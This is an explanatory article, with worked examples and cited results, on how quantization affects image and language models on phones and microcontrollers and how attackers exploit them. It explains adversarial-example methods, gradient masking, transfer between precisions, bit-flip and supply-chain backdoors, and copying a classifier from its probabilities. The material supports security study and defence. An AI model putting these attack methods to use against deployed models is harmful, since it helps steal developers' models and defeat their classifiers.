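# Quantized neural networks on edge devices and their exposure to attack

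## Why edge devices run quantized networks

A quantized neural network stores its numbers, and often does its arithmetic, in 8 or fewer bits per number, instead of the 32 or 16 used in training. Many of the networks in phones, cameras, doorbells and industrial sensors are quantized. Engineers call such machines edge devices because they sit at the outer edge of the internet, next to the person or thing they serve, while most large AI services run in data centres.

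According to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI in mobile phones by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), moving a model onto the device keeps private data there, gives faster answers and lets the model work without a connection. But the model then sits on hardware the developer does not control, and whoever holds the phone can query the model as often as they like, copy its file or tamper with it. Developers usually quantize the model when they move it, because many of these devices could not hold or run the original network. Quantization also changes the model a little, because rounding shifts some of its answers and confidences. Whether this helps an attacker, hinders one or does neither depends on the attacker's goal and access.

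### Weights, activations and probabilities

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an answer through many multiplications and additions, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by its own numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. It then passes the sums on, usually after a simple step such as replacing every negative number with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and they change with the input.

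The last layer of a classifier produces one score z for each class. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by dividing e^(z_i), for each class i, by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer, here 66.5 per cent for "cat". A language model does the same with many thousands of tokens (words and fragments of words) as its classes. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

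### What the hardware allows

*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) uses the STM32F4 as its example of a constrained device. This microcontroller, a small computer on one chip, has up to 384 KB of working memory (RAM) and at most 2 MB of flash storage. A network with one million weights, small by current standards, takes 4 MB at 32 bits per weight and does not fit in flash. At 8 bits it takes 1 MB, which leaves half the flash for the rest of the program. Activations also take up memory. A layer that reads eight maps of 96 by 96 values and writes eight more has to hold about 147,000 numbers at once. These take 590 KB at 32 bits, which is more than the available RAM, and 147 KB at 8 bits.

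A phone has about twenty thousand times as much RAM, and its models are correspondingly larger. A language model with 7 billion weights needs 28 GB at 32 bits (4 bytes) per weight, 14 GB at 16 bits, 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. A developer of mobile models estimates in Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026) that an app can rely on only about 2 GB of a phone's 8 GB, because the system shuts down apps that use too much. By that estimate, even the 4-bit version is too large. A model with 4 billion weights needs 2 GB at 4 bits, and this is roughly the largest 4-bit model that flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola run, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

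A model that fits into memory can still be slow, because an ordinary language model has to read practically all its weights from memory to produce each token. A phone with a single user cannot spread that reading over many requests as a data centre does. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed, and the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Measurements on Apple's chips in *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) support this. If a chip reads 70 GB a second, for example, the 7-billion-weight model can produce at most 5 tokens a second at 16 bits and 20 at 4 bits. Energy use also matters a good deal on a battery-powered device, and Bernhard and colleagues note that it grows with memory access, which in turn grows with the size of the model.

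Some chips require developers to quantize their networks. Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices, runs only models that consist entirely of 8-bit integers. According to Coral's *TensorFlow models on the Edge TPU*, the documentation for the chip, the compiler assigns the first unsupported operation and everything after it to the device's ordinary processor, and running even a small part of the model there can make it ten times slower. Similarly, STMicroelectronics' *Neural-ART* specifies that the compiler for the accelerator in the company's STM32N6 microcontrollers accepts quantized models only if both weights and activations are integers. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) observe in *Breaking TinyML* that most accelerators for microcontroller-class devices support only quantized networks. Anyone who attacks a model on such an accelerator is therefore attacking a quantized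 network, even if its developers trained it at higher precision.

### From real numbers to integers

The usual way of rounding comes from Google. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, worked out the scheme that the company adopted in TensorFlow Lite, its software for running models on phones and smaller devices. STMicroelectronics follows the same convention in its tools for microcontrollers. A stored integer q stands for the real value

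r = S(q − Z)

where the scale S is the size of one step and the zero point Z is the integer that stands for zero. To go the other way, the software divides r by S, rounds to the nearest integer, adds Z, and cuts off whatever falls outside the available range.

Jacob and colleagues restrict 8-bit weights to the integers from −127 to 127, because leaving out −128 permits faster arithmetic. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, zero is in the middle, so Z = 0, and 127 steps cover the distance from 0 to 1, so S = 1/127. A weight of 0.30 becomes 0.30 × 127 = 38.1, which rounds to 38, and the network then computes with 38/127 = 0.2992. With 4 bits, the integers run from −7 to 7 and S = 1/7. The same weight becomes 2.1, which rounds to 2, and the network computes with 2/7 = 0.2857. The error is about eighteen times larger, 0.0143 instead of 0.0008, and each weight in the layer can take only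 15 values instead of 255.

The zero point matters when the range is not centered on zero, as is often the case for activations. If the activations run from −1 to 3 and the integers run from 0 to 255, then S = 4/255 and Z = 64. An activation of zero becomes 64 and converts back to exactly zero. Jacob and colleagues require this property because networks often pad the borders of an image with zeros.

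The scheme pays off in the multiplication. Write q₁ for the weights of a layer, q₂ for the activations coming in and q₃ for one activation going out, each with its own scale and zero point. Substituting the rule above into the ordinary sum of products gives

q₃ = Z₃ + M × Σ (q₁ − Z₁)(q₂ − Z₂), with M = S₁S₂/S₃.

All the values in the calculation are integers except the multiplier M, which the developer knows before the model runs. Jacob and colleagues found that M was always between 0 and 1, so the chip can apply it with one integer multiplication and a right bit shift. The running total needs 32 bits because a layer adds up many products. The chip then scales the total down to 8 bits and clamps any value outside the 8-bit range. Rounding errors in the weights stay the same once the developer ships the model, while rounding errors in the activations arise anew with each input and carry into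 the next layer.

### Rounding after training, or during it

The method that takes the least effort is post-training quantization (PTQ), in which the developer trains the network as usual and then rounds its weights and activations. The weights can be rounded without any other data, but the developer has to know the range of the activations, so the conversion software runs a set of typical inputs through the network and records the values. In its instructions, Coral asks for a representative dataset in the style of the original training data for this step.

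Jacob and colleagues report that PTQ works well for large networks but badly for small ones, for two common reasons. First, different channels of a layer (the separate feature detectors within it) can have weights whose ranges differ more than a hundredfold, which makes one shared scale far too coarse for the channels with the smallest ranges. Second, a few extreme weights can stretch the range for all the others. Adding a single weight of 10 to the example above shows the second effect. S rises to 10/127, so 0.30 becomes 3.81, rounds to 4 and converts back to 0.315. The error at 8 bits is now slightly larger than it was at 4 bits without the outlier.

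Quantization-aware training (QAT) lets the network adapt to rounding. During training, the software stores the weights as floating-point numbers so it can adjust them by tiny amounts, but it rounds them each time it computes an answer, just as the device will later. Training therefore corrects for errors that include those caused by rounding. However, training relies on slopes to adjust the weights, and a rounded function is flat except where it jumps, so its slope is either zero or undefined. The common remedy, which Bernhard and colleagues describe under the name straight-through estimator, is to round when computing the answer but ignore most of the rounding when computing slopes. Attacks that rely on slopes face the same problem.

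Jacob and colleagues measured how quantization affects a network's accuracy, speed and size. At 8 bits, the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier too heavy for the phones of the time, fell from 76.4 to 74.9 per cent on the ImageNet test. A small object detector for phones scored 16.6 instead of 16.7 and ran in 61 milliseconds instead of 121 on a fast core of the chip in Google's Pixel 2. Every model shrank to a quarter of its size. In a classifier of facial attributes, 8-bit weights and activations lowered average precision by 0.9 per cent relative to the floating-point model. Going below 8 bits did more harm to the weights than to the activations: the loss was 3.5 per cent with only the activations at 4 bits, 11.4 with only the weights at 4 bits, and 14.0 with both. These were small vision networks in 2017, and large language models tolerate 4-bit weights much better.

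Quantization can round the weights alone or the activations as well. Weights-only quantization shrinks the file and reduces memory traffic, but the chip converts the weights back to floating-point numbers before it multiplies. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3n model card* describes a typical case from 2025, with 4-bit integer weights and floating-point activations. For a language model with one user, this captures most of the benefit because reading the weights takes most of the time. Full integer quantization also rounds the activations, and integer-only accelerators require it. Practice varies on phones. The developer behind Separate Concerns also rounds activations in models where they take up a lot of memory.

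### What runs on devices in 2026

Google's open-weight Gemma 4 mixes several precisions in one model. *Gemma 4 QAT models*, Google's June 2026 announcement, describes a format for phones that cuts some of the parts that generate tokens to 2 bits and keeps the core reasoning layers at higher precision. The developers also fix the activation scales during training so that the phone doesn't have to compute them for each input. In this format, E2B, the smaller of the two Gemma 4 versions for phones, takes 1 GB of memory. A copy of the model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists 2-, 4- and 8-bit weights, with 0.8 GB in memory for text alone and a further 1.12 GB of vocabulary tables that the phone can map in from storage. Google's *Gemma 4* documentation reports that E2B generates 52 tokens a second on the graphics processor of a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra and 8 on a Raspberry Pi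 5, a single-board computer for hobbyists.

Gemma 4 is also the basis for the next version of Gemini Nano, the language model that Google supplies with Android. In April, Google (2026) reported that more than 140 million devices had Gemini Nano.

Apple's third generation of models, announced in June 2026, includes two for its devices. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion weights, and AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. Apple compressed both with quantization-aware training but does not state the resulting precision. The larger model's weights would take 10 GB at 4 bits each and 5 GB at 2 bits, so the full model stays in flash storage. The device loads a selection of weights into working memory for each prompt, because the connection between flash and memory is too slow to swap weights at every token. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025)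 reports 2-bit quantization-aware training for the previous 3-billion-weight model. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* disputes that the scheme is uniformly 2-bit and describes it as low-bit palettization, in which each stored number points to an entry in a short table of values. The values in such a table need not be evenly spaced, so the rule r = S(q − Z) does not describe every low-bit model.

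Language models are a small part of what a phone runs, and the smaller models are often not quantized. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and weight files from Apple's operating systems. Only 262 were labeled as using quantized storage, and that count includes 16-bit floating-point numbers, which many engineers would not call quantized. The share understates how common quantization is among neural networks, because the collection also includes decision trees and many duplicates. The count also excludes the network that detects Siri's wake word, which ships in 8-bit form, because of how the researchers defined the category.

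Neural networks on microcontrollers normally use an 8-bit format. STMicroelectronics' conversion tool also accepts 32-bit floating-point networks, if they are small enough to fit, and networks with 1-bit weights, according to the company's data brief.

### What an attacker wants and can reach

A common aim of attacks on deployed models is model extraction, which means obtaining the target model's weights, or a working copy of its behaviour, without permission. An attacker who can only query the target sends it many inputs, records the outputs and trains their own model, the surrogate, to reproduce them. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and target agree. It can be high even when the two models have entirely different weights.

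The other aim is to make the model fail on chosen inputs. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Formally, if a classifier f classifies an input x correctly, an adversarial example is an input x′ within a small distance ε of x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x). Huckelberry and colleagues use the customary limit for images, 8/255, so each colour value of a pixel can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In a targeted attack, the attacker also picks the wrong answer that the model should give. Adversarial examples made on one model often work on another, which is called transfer, so an attacker who wants to fool a device has a reason to copy its model first.

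How far an attacker gets depends on their access to the network. The narrowest useful access is to hard labels, where the attacker supplies inputs and learns only the winning class. A doorbell camera that switches a pin on its circuit board when it detects a person gives this kind of access. Huckelberry and colleagues assume an attacker who feeds images straight into the wires from the sensor and watches the pin. Although this attacker has the device in hand, they see only the winning class for each image, not what happens inside the network.

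Soft labels are the full list of class probabilities. In the cat example, the hard label is just "cat", while the soft label also shows that the model gave "dog" nearly three times the probability of "fox". An attacker therefore learns more from each query and can see small changes to an input shift the probabilities long before they change the top class. An app that displays confidence scores, or a programming interface that returns them, gives anyone this access.

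An attacker who has the model file no longer needs to query the model. Phone apps store their models in a few well-known formats, such as LiteRT's .tflite and Apple's .mlmodel, which contain both the network's structure and its weights. Huang and colleagues treat reading such a file and altering it as two separate dangers. Theft exposes the developer's trade secret, whereas an altered file can make the model behave incorrectly for as long as the file stays on the owner's device. Unpacking an app is sometimes enough to get the file, but changing one of the system's own models on an iPhone requires control over how the phone starts up, as Agyemang and colleagues explain.

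Physical access matters most when an attacker cannot read the model file, for example because a microcontroller blocks reads of its flash memory, or because the model runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip whose memory even the operating system cannot read. An attacker with physical access can infer the weights from side channels, such as the chip's power use or radio emissions while it computes. The attacker can also disturb the hardware to flip single bits in the stored weights.

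A supply-chain attacker acts before deployment and may never touch the device. The attacker either publishes a model that others will build into their products or tampers with the tools that convert it. The aim is usually to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen. Developers commonly download a full-precision model, test it, and only then round it for the device, so they ship a slightly different model from the one they tested.

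## How rounding moves decision boundaries and confidences

A classifier with two inputs, a and b, and two weights can show how rounding moves a decision boundary. It computes the score z = 0.30a − 0.52b and outputs class A if z is positive and class B otherwise. The boundary is the line z = 0, or b = 0.577a, with class A below it and class B above.

Rounding the weights to 4 bits with a scale of 1/7 turns 0.30 into 0.2857, as in the earlier example, and 0.52 into 4/7 = 0.5714. The boundary depends on the ratio of the two weights, and since one shrank and the other grew, it tilts to b = 0.5a. The input a = 1, b = 0.54 had a score of 0.019 and belonged to class A, but its score is now −0.023, which puts it in class B. At 8 bits the weights become 38/127 and 66/127, the boundary is b = 0.576a, and the input stays in class A.

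Suppose that a is always 1 and that b is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The 4-bit version then gives a different answer from the original on 7.7 per cent of inputs, those with b between 0.5 and 0.577, and the 8-bit version on about 0.1 per cent. The effect on accuracy depends on where the true boundary is. If the right answer changes from A to B at b = 0.538, halfway between the original and 4-bit boundaries, the original classifier is wrong on the 3.8 per cent of inputs just above that point and the 4-bit version on the 3.8 per cent just below it, so both are 96.2 per cent accurate. A developer who compares only their accuracies will not see that 7.7 per cent of the answers have changed.

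An input's predicted class flips when rounding moves its score towards zero by more than the score's original distance from zero. The input (1, 0.1) scores 0.248 before rounding and 0.229 after, so its class stays the same. The score of (1, 0.54) starts only 0.019 from zero and moves by 0.042, so its class flips.

### Changed answers behind the same accuracy

In a real network, the errors from millions of weights add up to a shift in the final score that nobody can work out by hand. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, treat this shift as random noise. They studied reward models, networks that score the answers of a language model so that other software can pick the better one. The decision between two answers depends only on the margin m, the difference between their scores. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the probability that rounding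 reverses the decision is

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A tie flips half the time, a margin of one σ flips 16 per cent of the time, and a margin of three σ about once in 700 cases.

Shewale and colleagues compared 16-bit reward models with several 4-bit versions of each. In all 30 combinations of model and rounding method, at least 89 per cent of the decisions that flipped had margins below two σ. The formula predicts the number of flips less accurately. It overestimated the number in all 30 cases, typically by 20 to 45 per cent, and the researchers do not explain why. For language models that judge by answering "A" or "B", it sometimes underestimated the number. It predicted that 23.6 per cent of one model's decisions would flip, but 37.6 per cent did.

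Model size made a large difference. In a model with 0.6 billion weights, a quarter of all decisions had margins below two σ, compared with 7 per cent in a model with 8 billion weights from the same family. One common 4-bit format flipped 6.8 per cent of the smaller model's decisions and 1.2 per cent of the larger model's. Edge devices run the smaller models, so they are more exposed to these flips. A benchmark score can stay almost the same even when many decisions change. A reward model with 1 billion weights scored 88.41 per cent before rounding and 88.38 after, although 119 of its 2,985 decisions changed, because 60 changed for the worse and 59 for the better.

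*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "flips" for such changes. The paper compared six ways of quantizing language models on seven tests and found accuracies within 2 per cent of the 16-bit originals, though up to 13.6 per cent of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It is odd that the gains and losses nearly cancel, because on a test with four options a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer that changes can move to either of two other wrong options.

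Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the probabilities a model gives its best and second-best options. For Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, on the exam-style questions of the MMLU test, the gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Wrong answers are therefore easier to change. One 4-bit method changed 5.0 per cent of this model's right answers and 13.2 per cent of its wrong ones. At those rates, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right loses 3 right answers and changes 5.3 wrong ones. If a third of those wrong answers become right, accuracy falls by little more than a point, even though about eight answers have changed. The researchers found that the share is usually higher than a third, which makes the fall in accuracy even smaller.

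The number of bits is only a rough guide to how many answers rounding will change. Using the SmoothQuant method to round both the weights and activations of Yi, a 34-billion-weight model, to 8 bits changed 36.4 per cent of its right answers on MMLU. Three 4-bit methods changed between 3.4 and 6.0 per cent.

Some of these differences could have causes other than rounding. A quantized model often runs on different software from the original, and even restarting the same software can change the last digits of a result. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) separated the effects of these causes from those of quantization in two models that choose one option from a fixed list. On 2,400 questions, restarts, changes of software and changes in how the computer grouped the questions altered between 0 and 0.92 per cent of the answers. Quantization to 8 bits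 altered 0.9 to 2.1 per cent, and quantization to 4 bits altered 3.5 to 5.8 per cent. The 4-bit effect is therefore clearly larger than the variation from other causes, but the smallest 8-bit effects are hard to distinguish from it.

On a set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of a 27-billion-weight model got only six fewer right than the original, but 1,000 of its answers had changed: 436 from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong option to another. The original model's confidence in an answer was a good guide to whether it would change. For a smaller model, with 9 billion weights, the questions originally answered with less than 70 per cent confidence made up a sixth of the set. They accounted for all the changed answers in one 8-bit version and 86 to 90 per cent of those in the 4-bit versions. One 4-bit version still changed 11 of the 18,125 answers originally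 given with at least 90 per cent confidence.

The same pattern holds for image classifiers on small devices. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that 8-bit rounding changed the predicted class of 27 out of 1,000 images in a small network. The original network's confidence averaged 0.42 on those images and never exceeded 0.5, compared with an average of 0.83 on the whole set. Rounding changed 8.0 and 6.8 per cent of the answers from two larger classifiers, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, and the changes were identical on two different ARM processors. Someone who finds such an image on one device can therefore expect its predicted class to change on others that run the same model file.

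Converting a model for a device does not by itself change its answers. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) finds that 32-bit conversions reproduced every decision of the original, on 7,854 images for each vision model. At 8 bits, the results depended heavily on the conversion software. The same EfficientNet, a compact image classifier, changed 17 per cent of its answers when converted with Meta's ExecuTorch and 98 per cent with Nvidia's TensorRT. The second figure reflects a failed conversion that any accuracy test would reveal, but losses of a few per cent are harder to notice.

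Scores can also shift a lot without changing the answer. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) finds that, in a model that answers questions about pictures, 4-bit weights shifted the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" more than 8-bit weights did, although only 265 of 9,000 answers changed. Only an attacker with access to soft labels can observe such shifts.

### Staircases and vanishing slopes

So far only the weights have been rounded, which leaves z a smooth function of a and b, so a slightly larger b gives a slightly smaller score. Rounding the activations makes the score change in steps. If the device keeps the original weights but rounds b to 2 bits, the rounded value can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With a = 1, the score can then only be 0.300, 0.127, −0.047 or −0.220. The class switches at b = 0.5, where the rounded value jumps from 1/3 to 2/3.

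Many attacks use the slope of the model's score to decide how to change the input. An attacker who can only query the model estimates the slope with respect to b by trying two nearby values and dividing the difference in score by the distance between them. The true slope is −0.52. At b = 0.45, the values 0.44 and 0.46 give the same score, so the estimate is zero and the attacker cannot tell which way to change b. At b = 0.495, the two values fall on either side of the step, and the estimate is −8.7, about seventeen times too steep. With 8-bit activations, the steps are only 1/255 wide, so the same probe spans about five of them and gives roughly the right slope. With a much finer probe, the two values would again usually give the same score.

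This is gradient masking, in which the slopes become useless to the attacker but the boundary is no harder to reach. In the example, changing b by 0.05 still takes the input from 0.45 to the boundary. An attacker with the model file can easily get around the masking by using the straight-through estimator, the same method that makes quantization-aware training possible. The estimator ignores the rounding, so it returns a slope of −0.52 even on the flat parts.

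Bernhard and colleagues tested how much protection this gives. They trained image classifiers on two standard datasets of small images, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers). For each dataset they trained one full-precision network and eight quantized ones, using 1, 2, 3 or 4 bits for either the weights alone or both weights and activations. On CIFAR-10, the full-precision network was 89 per cent accurate. Most of the quantized networks came within two percentage points of that, but the one with 1-bit weights and activations reached only 79 per cent.

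Bernhard and colleagues then attacked the networks in several ways. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the slope of the model's error for every pixel and takes one step in the direction that increases the error. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses slopes, here from the straight-through estimator, to search for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. ZOO runs a similar search using only queries and estimates each slope from two nearby points, as in the example above. SPSA also relies on queries, but it changes all pixels at once in random directions and averages many estimates. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the networks still classified correctly under attack, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

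| Network | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | ZOO | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-bit weights only | 19 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 18 | 5 | 73 | 0 |
| 2-bit weights and activations | 19 | 6 | 83 | 0 |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 66 | 11 | 56 | 16 |

ZOO works perfectly when only the weights are quantized, but fails once the activations are. SPSA, which needs no more access than ZOO, fools the 2-bit network on every image because averaging over many random directions smooths out the steps created by rounding. Tested with ZOO alone, the same network would look almost immune. Only the 1-bit network partly resisted all four attacks, and it was much less accurate to begin with.

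When ZOO did succeed against networks with 1- to 3-bit activations, it needed much smaller changes than against the full-precision network. Bernhard and colleagues take this as a sign that ZOO estimates the true slope better than the straight-through estimator where the surface is smooth. Alternatively, ZOO may have succeeded only on images that were already close to a boundary.

These networks are from 2019 and use fewer bits than the 8-bit models now common on microcontrollers, so their masking is probably stronger than on a typical device. The difference between rounding weights and rounding activations still matters in practice, because integer-only accelerators always produce this kind of staircase and phone-based language models with only their weights rounded do not.

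### Why attacks transfer less well between precisions

An attacker who cannot get useful gradients from the device can make adversarial examples on another model and hope they transfer. Bernhard and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between full-precision and quantized networks, and proposed two reasons.

Rounding can erase an attacker's change or enlarge it. In the example with 2-bit rounding, raising b from 0.52 to 0.60 has no effect, because both values round to 2/3. A much smaller change, from 0.49 to 0.51, raises the rounded value from 1/3 to 2/3. Bernhard and colleagues call the erasing effect quantization shift and illustrate it with a toy network. For the enlarging effect, they cite earlier work by Lin, Gan and Han, who found that rounding activations can either dampen or amplify an attack, depending on the attack's size and the number of bits.

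The other reason is gradient misalignment, which means that the two networks' gradients point in different directions. The researchers measured this by computing the cosine between the gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine was close to 0 for networks of different precision, so a step that increases one network's error the most has little effect on the other's.

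Rounding may not be the only cause of the misalignment. In the two-weight classifier, the original and 4-bit slopes point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.998. Bernhard and colleagues trained each quantized network with the rounding in place instead of rounding the finished full-precision network, and separately trained networks can differ in their slopes even at equal precision. Comparing two full-precision networks from separate training runs would have shown how much of the misalignment rounding caused. Post-training quantization changes the original weights only by the rounding error, so the slopes are likely to stay closer together.

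"Weak" transfer still does a lot of damage. Adversarial examples made on the full-precision CIFAR-10 network with BIM, a version of FGSM that takes many small steps, cut that network's own accuracy to 7 per cent. The same images cut the accuracy of the network with 4-bit weights and activations from 88 to 26 per cent. The 3-bit network fell to 38 per cent and the 1-bit network to 64 per cent. Examples made with BIM on the 1-bit network barely affected the full-precision network, which stayed at 88 per cent, one point below its normal accuracy.

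Older measurements give little support to the claim that transfer attacks often work better against quantized models than against full-precision ones. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on language models outside data centres, makes this claim on the grounds that the smooth slopes of a full-precision surrogate approximate the general direction of the quantized model's slopes. But when Bernhard and colleagues used BIM to make adversarial examples on a network with 1-bit weights and ordinary activations, the full-precision target's accuracy fell to 20 per cent, while targets with quantized weights and activations fell to between 23 and 64 per cent. In some other pairings a 4-bit target did slightly worse than the full-precision one, but these results do not suggest that quantized targets are generally easier to attack.

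Bernhard and colleagues also tried to use poor transfer as a defence. They ran the full-precision network alongside four quantized ones and accepted an answer only if at least four of the five agreed, or all five for SVHN, the house-number dataset. The group answered 87 per cent of ordinary images. It rejected or correctly classified 60 per cent of the Carlini-Wagner examples made on the full-precision network for CIFAR-10, and more than 80 per cent of those for SVHN. They point out that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows about it. It also requires the device to store five networks, including the large one that quantization was supposed to replace.

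### Confidences in steps

A fully quantized classifier also rounds the probabilities it reports. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, which covers the current version of TensorFlow Lite, sets the softmax output to a scale of 1/256 and a zero point of −128. The integers from −128 to 127 therefore represent probabilities from 0 to 255/256 in steps of 1/256, or about 0.4 percentage points. For example, probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for cat, dog and fox become 170/256, 63/256 and 23/256, or about 0.664, 0.246 and 0.090.

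Rounding a probability to the nearest 1/256 loses little when the model is uncertain, but more at the extremes. Any probability above 99.4 per cent becomes 255/256, and any below 0.2 per cent becomes zero. A classifier with a thousand classes will usually report zero for most of them, which removes much of what makes soft labels more informative than hard ones. An attacker who changes an image slightly and watches the confidence will also see it move in steps, which are widest where the model is most confident. With two classes, the difference between their scores can change by about 0.5 around a confidence of 99 per cent before the reported number changes, compared with 0.016 near 50 per cent. Developers can avoid this rounding by leaving the last step in floating-point arithmetic, if the chip permits it.

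Rounding inside the network can also change how well its confidences match its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent are right. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, usually computed over groups of answers with similar confidence. In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) compared language models before and after 4-bit rounding with GPTQ. This form of post-training quantization rounds the weights layer by layer and uses sample text to keep the error small. They tested the models on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. The average probability of the true answer fell in all four models of about 7 billion weights, from 56.8 to 53.7 per cent in LLaMA and from 50.4 to 49.8 per cent in OPT. The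 probabilities shifted most on questions where the original model had low confidence, in line with the studies of flipped answers.

The fall probably reflects mostly an increase in confident mistakes, rather than greater hesitancy. The models' average confidence in their chosen answers was above 96 per cent both before and after rounding, and about 95 per cent even when the answer was wrong. Before rounding, the average probability of the true answer was also almost equal to the accuracy, at 56.8 against 56.9 per cent for LLaMA. The additional confident mistakes also raised LLaMA's calibration error on HellaSwag by 4.1 points, from an already high 37.8. Proskurina and colleagues describe such increases as the general trend, but there were exceptions. The smallest BLOOM model's calibration error, for example, fell by nearly 3 points on a set of yes-or-no questions.

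More recent models do not show the trend. Blagojevich and Sunderland predicted, before seeing any results, that calibration would suffer before accuracy did, but they found otherwise. The calibration error of their 27-billion-weight model was 2.5 per cent at 16 bits and 2.3 and 2.4 per cent in two 4-bit versions, one of which had lost 0.65 points of accuracy. The Brier score, which averages the squared error of the individual probabilities, got slightly worse. These models started out far better calibrated than LLaMA and chose from fixed lists of options, which may explain why they do not show the trend.

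An average can also hide differences between subject areas. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, put the same 3,000 trivia questions to Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, once at 16 bits and once in a format with about 5 bits per weight, and measured how well the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. One measure was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On this measure, the four subject areas ranked in the same order at both precisions, from arts (0.68 at 16 bits and 0.71 at 5) down to science (0.64 and 0.62). On the M-ratio, which adjusts for how hard the questions are for the model, arts fell from first place at 16 bits to last at 5.

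Cacioli traces the reversal to the adjustment, because the areas kept their order when ranked by the model's underlying ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The adjustment divides by a number that was small in several areas, which makes the ratio unstable. The model also sampled its answers at random from its probabilities, so two runs would have differed somewhat even at the same precision. The result is too weak to show that rounding damages the model's confidence in particular subjects. But a developer who relies on a confidence threshold, for instance to pass doubtful questions to a larger model, has reason to set it using the quantized model rather than the original.

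## Copying a quantized image classifier from its predictions

An attacker who can read a classifier's probabilities can train a surrogate on them without opening the model file. In the experiments published so far, ordinary quantization has made little difference to this kind of copying, even though rounding changes some of the target's answers and makes its probabilities move in steps. Developers who want protection therefore have to add it deliberately.

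### How a surrogate learns from probabilities

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) described a simple attack that copies a classifier from its predictions, now usually called KnockoffNets. The attacker gathers many images, which need not come from the target's subject area, sends them to the target, and stores each one with the probabilities it returns. The attacker then takes a network that already recognizes everyday objects and trains it on these pairs until its probabilities roughly match the target's. Recovering the target's own weights from queries takes other methods.

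During this training, the software adjusts the surrogate to lower the cross-entropy

−Σ yᵢ ln ŷᵢ

where yᵢ is the target's probability for class i and ŷᵢ is the surrogate's. Suppose the target tells cats, dogs and foxes apart, and the attacker sends it a photo of a wolf. The target returns 0.60 for dog, 0.35 for fox and 0.05 for cat. One candidate surrogate gives the same three numbers. Another gives 0.60 for dog, 0.05 for fox and 0.35 for cat, so it treats the wolf as far more catlike than the target does. Measured against the soft label, the first candidate has a cross-entropy of 0.82 and the second 1.41, so training favours the first. With only the hard label "dog", y is 1 for dog and 0 for the other classes, and both candidates score −ln 0.60 = 0.51. Training on the hard label would also keep pushing the surrogate towards 100 per cent "dog", although the target is unsure.

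Orekondy and colleagues measured how much less accurate an attacker's surrogate becomes when the target returns less information. For a target with 256 classes of objects, a surrogate trained on hard labels alone reached 76 to 84 per cent of the accuracy of one trained on the full probabilities. With the two highest probabilities it reached 91 per cent, and with the top five 96 per cent. Rounding all the probabilities to two decimals reduced the surrogate's accuracy by only about 1 per cent. LiteRT's 8-bit outputs have finer steps than that, so they should be almost as useful for copying as unrounded ones. Many of the smaller probabilities become zero in 8-bit outputs, but this matters little because the few largest carry most of the useful information.

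### Public images and generated ones

To test the whole attack, Orekondy and colleagues trained classifiers of everyday objects, birds, indoor scenes and stages of a diabetic eye disease. They copied each one with 60,000 random images from ImageNet, a public collection of photographs. The surrogates were 82 to 96 per cent as accurate as their targets. The bird classifier correctly labelled 76.5 per cent of the test images and its surrogate 68.0 per cent, even though only about 1 per cent of the 200 bird species had a matching ImageNet class.

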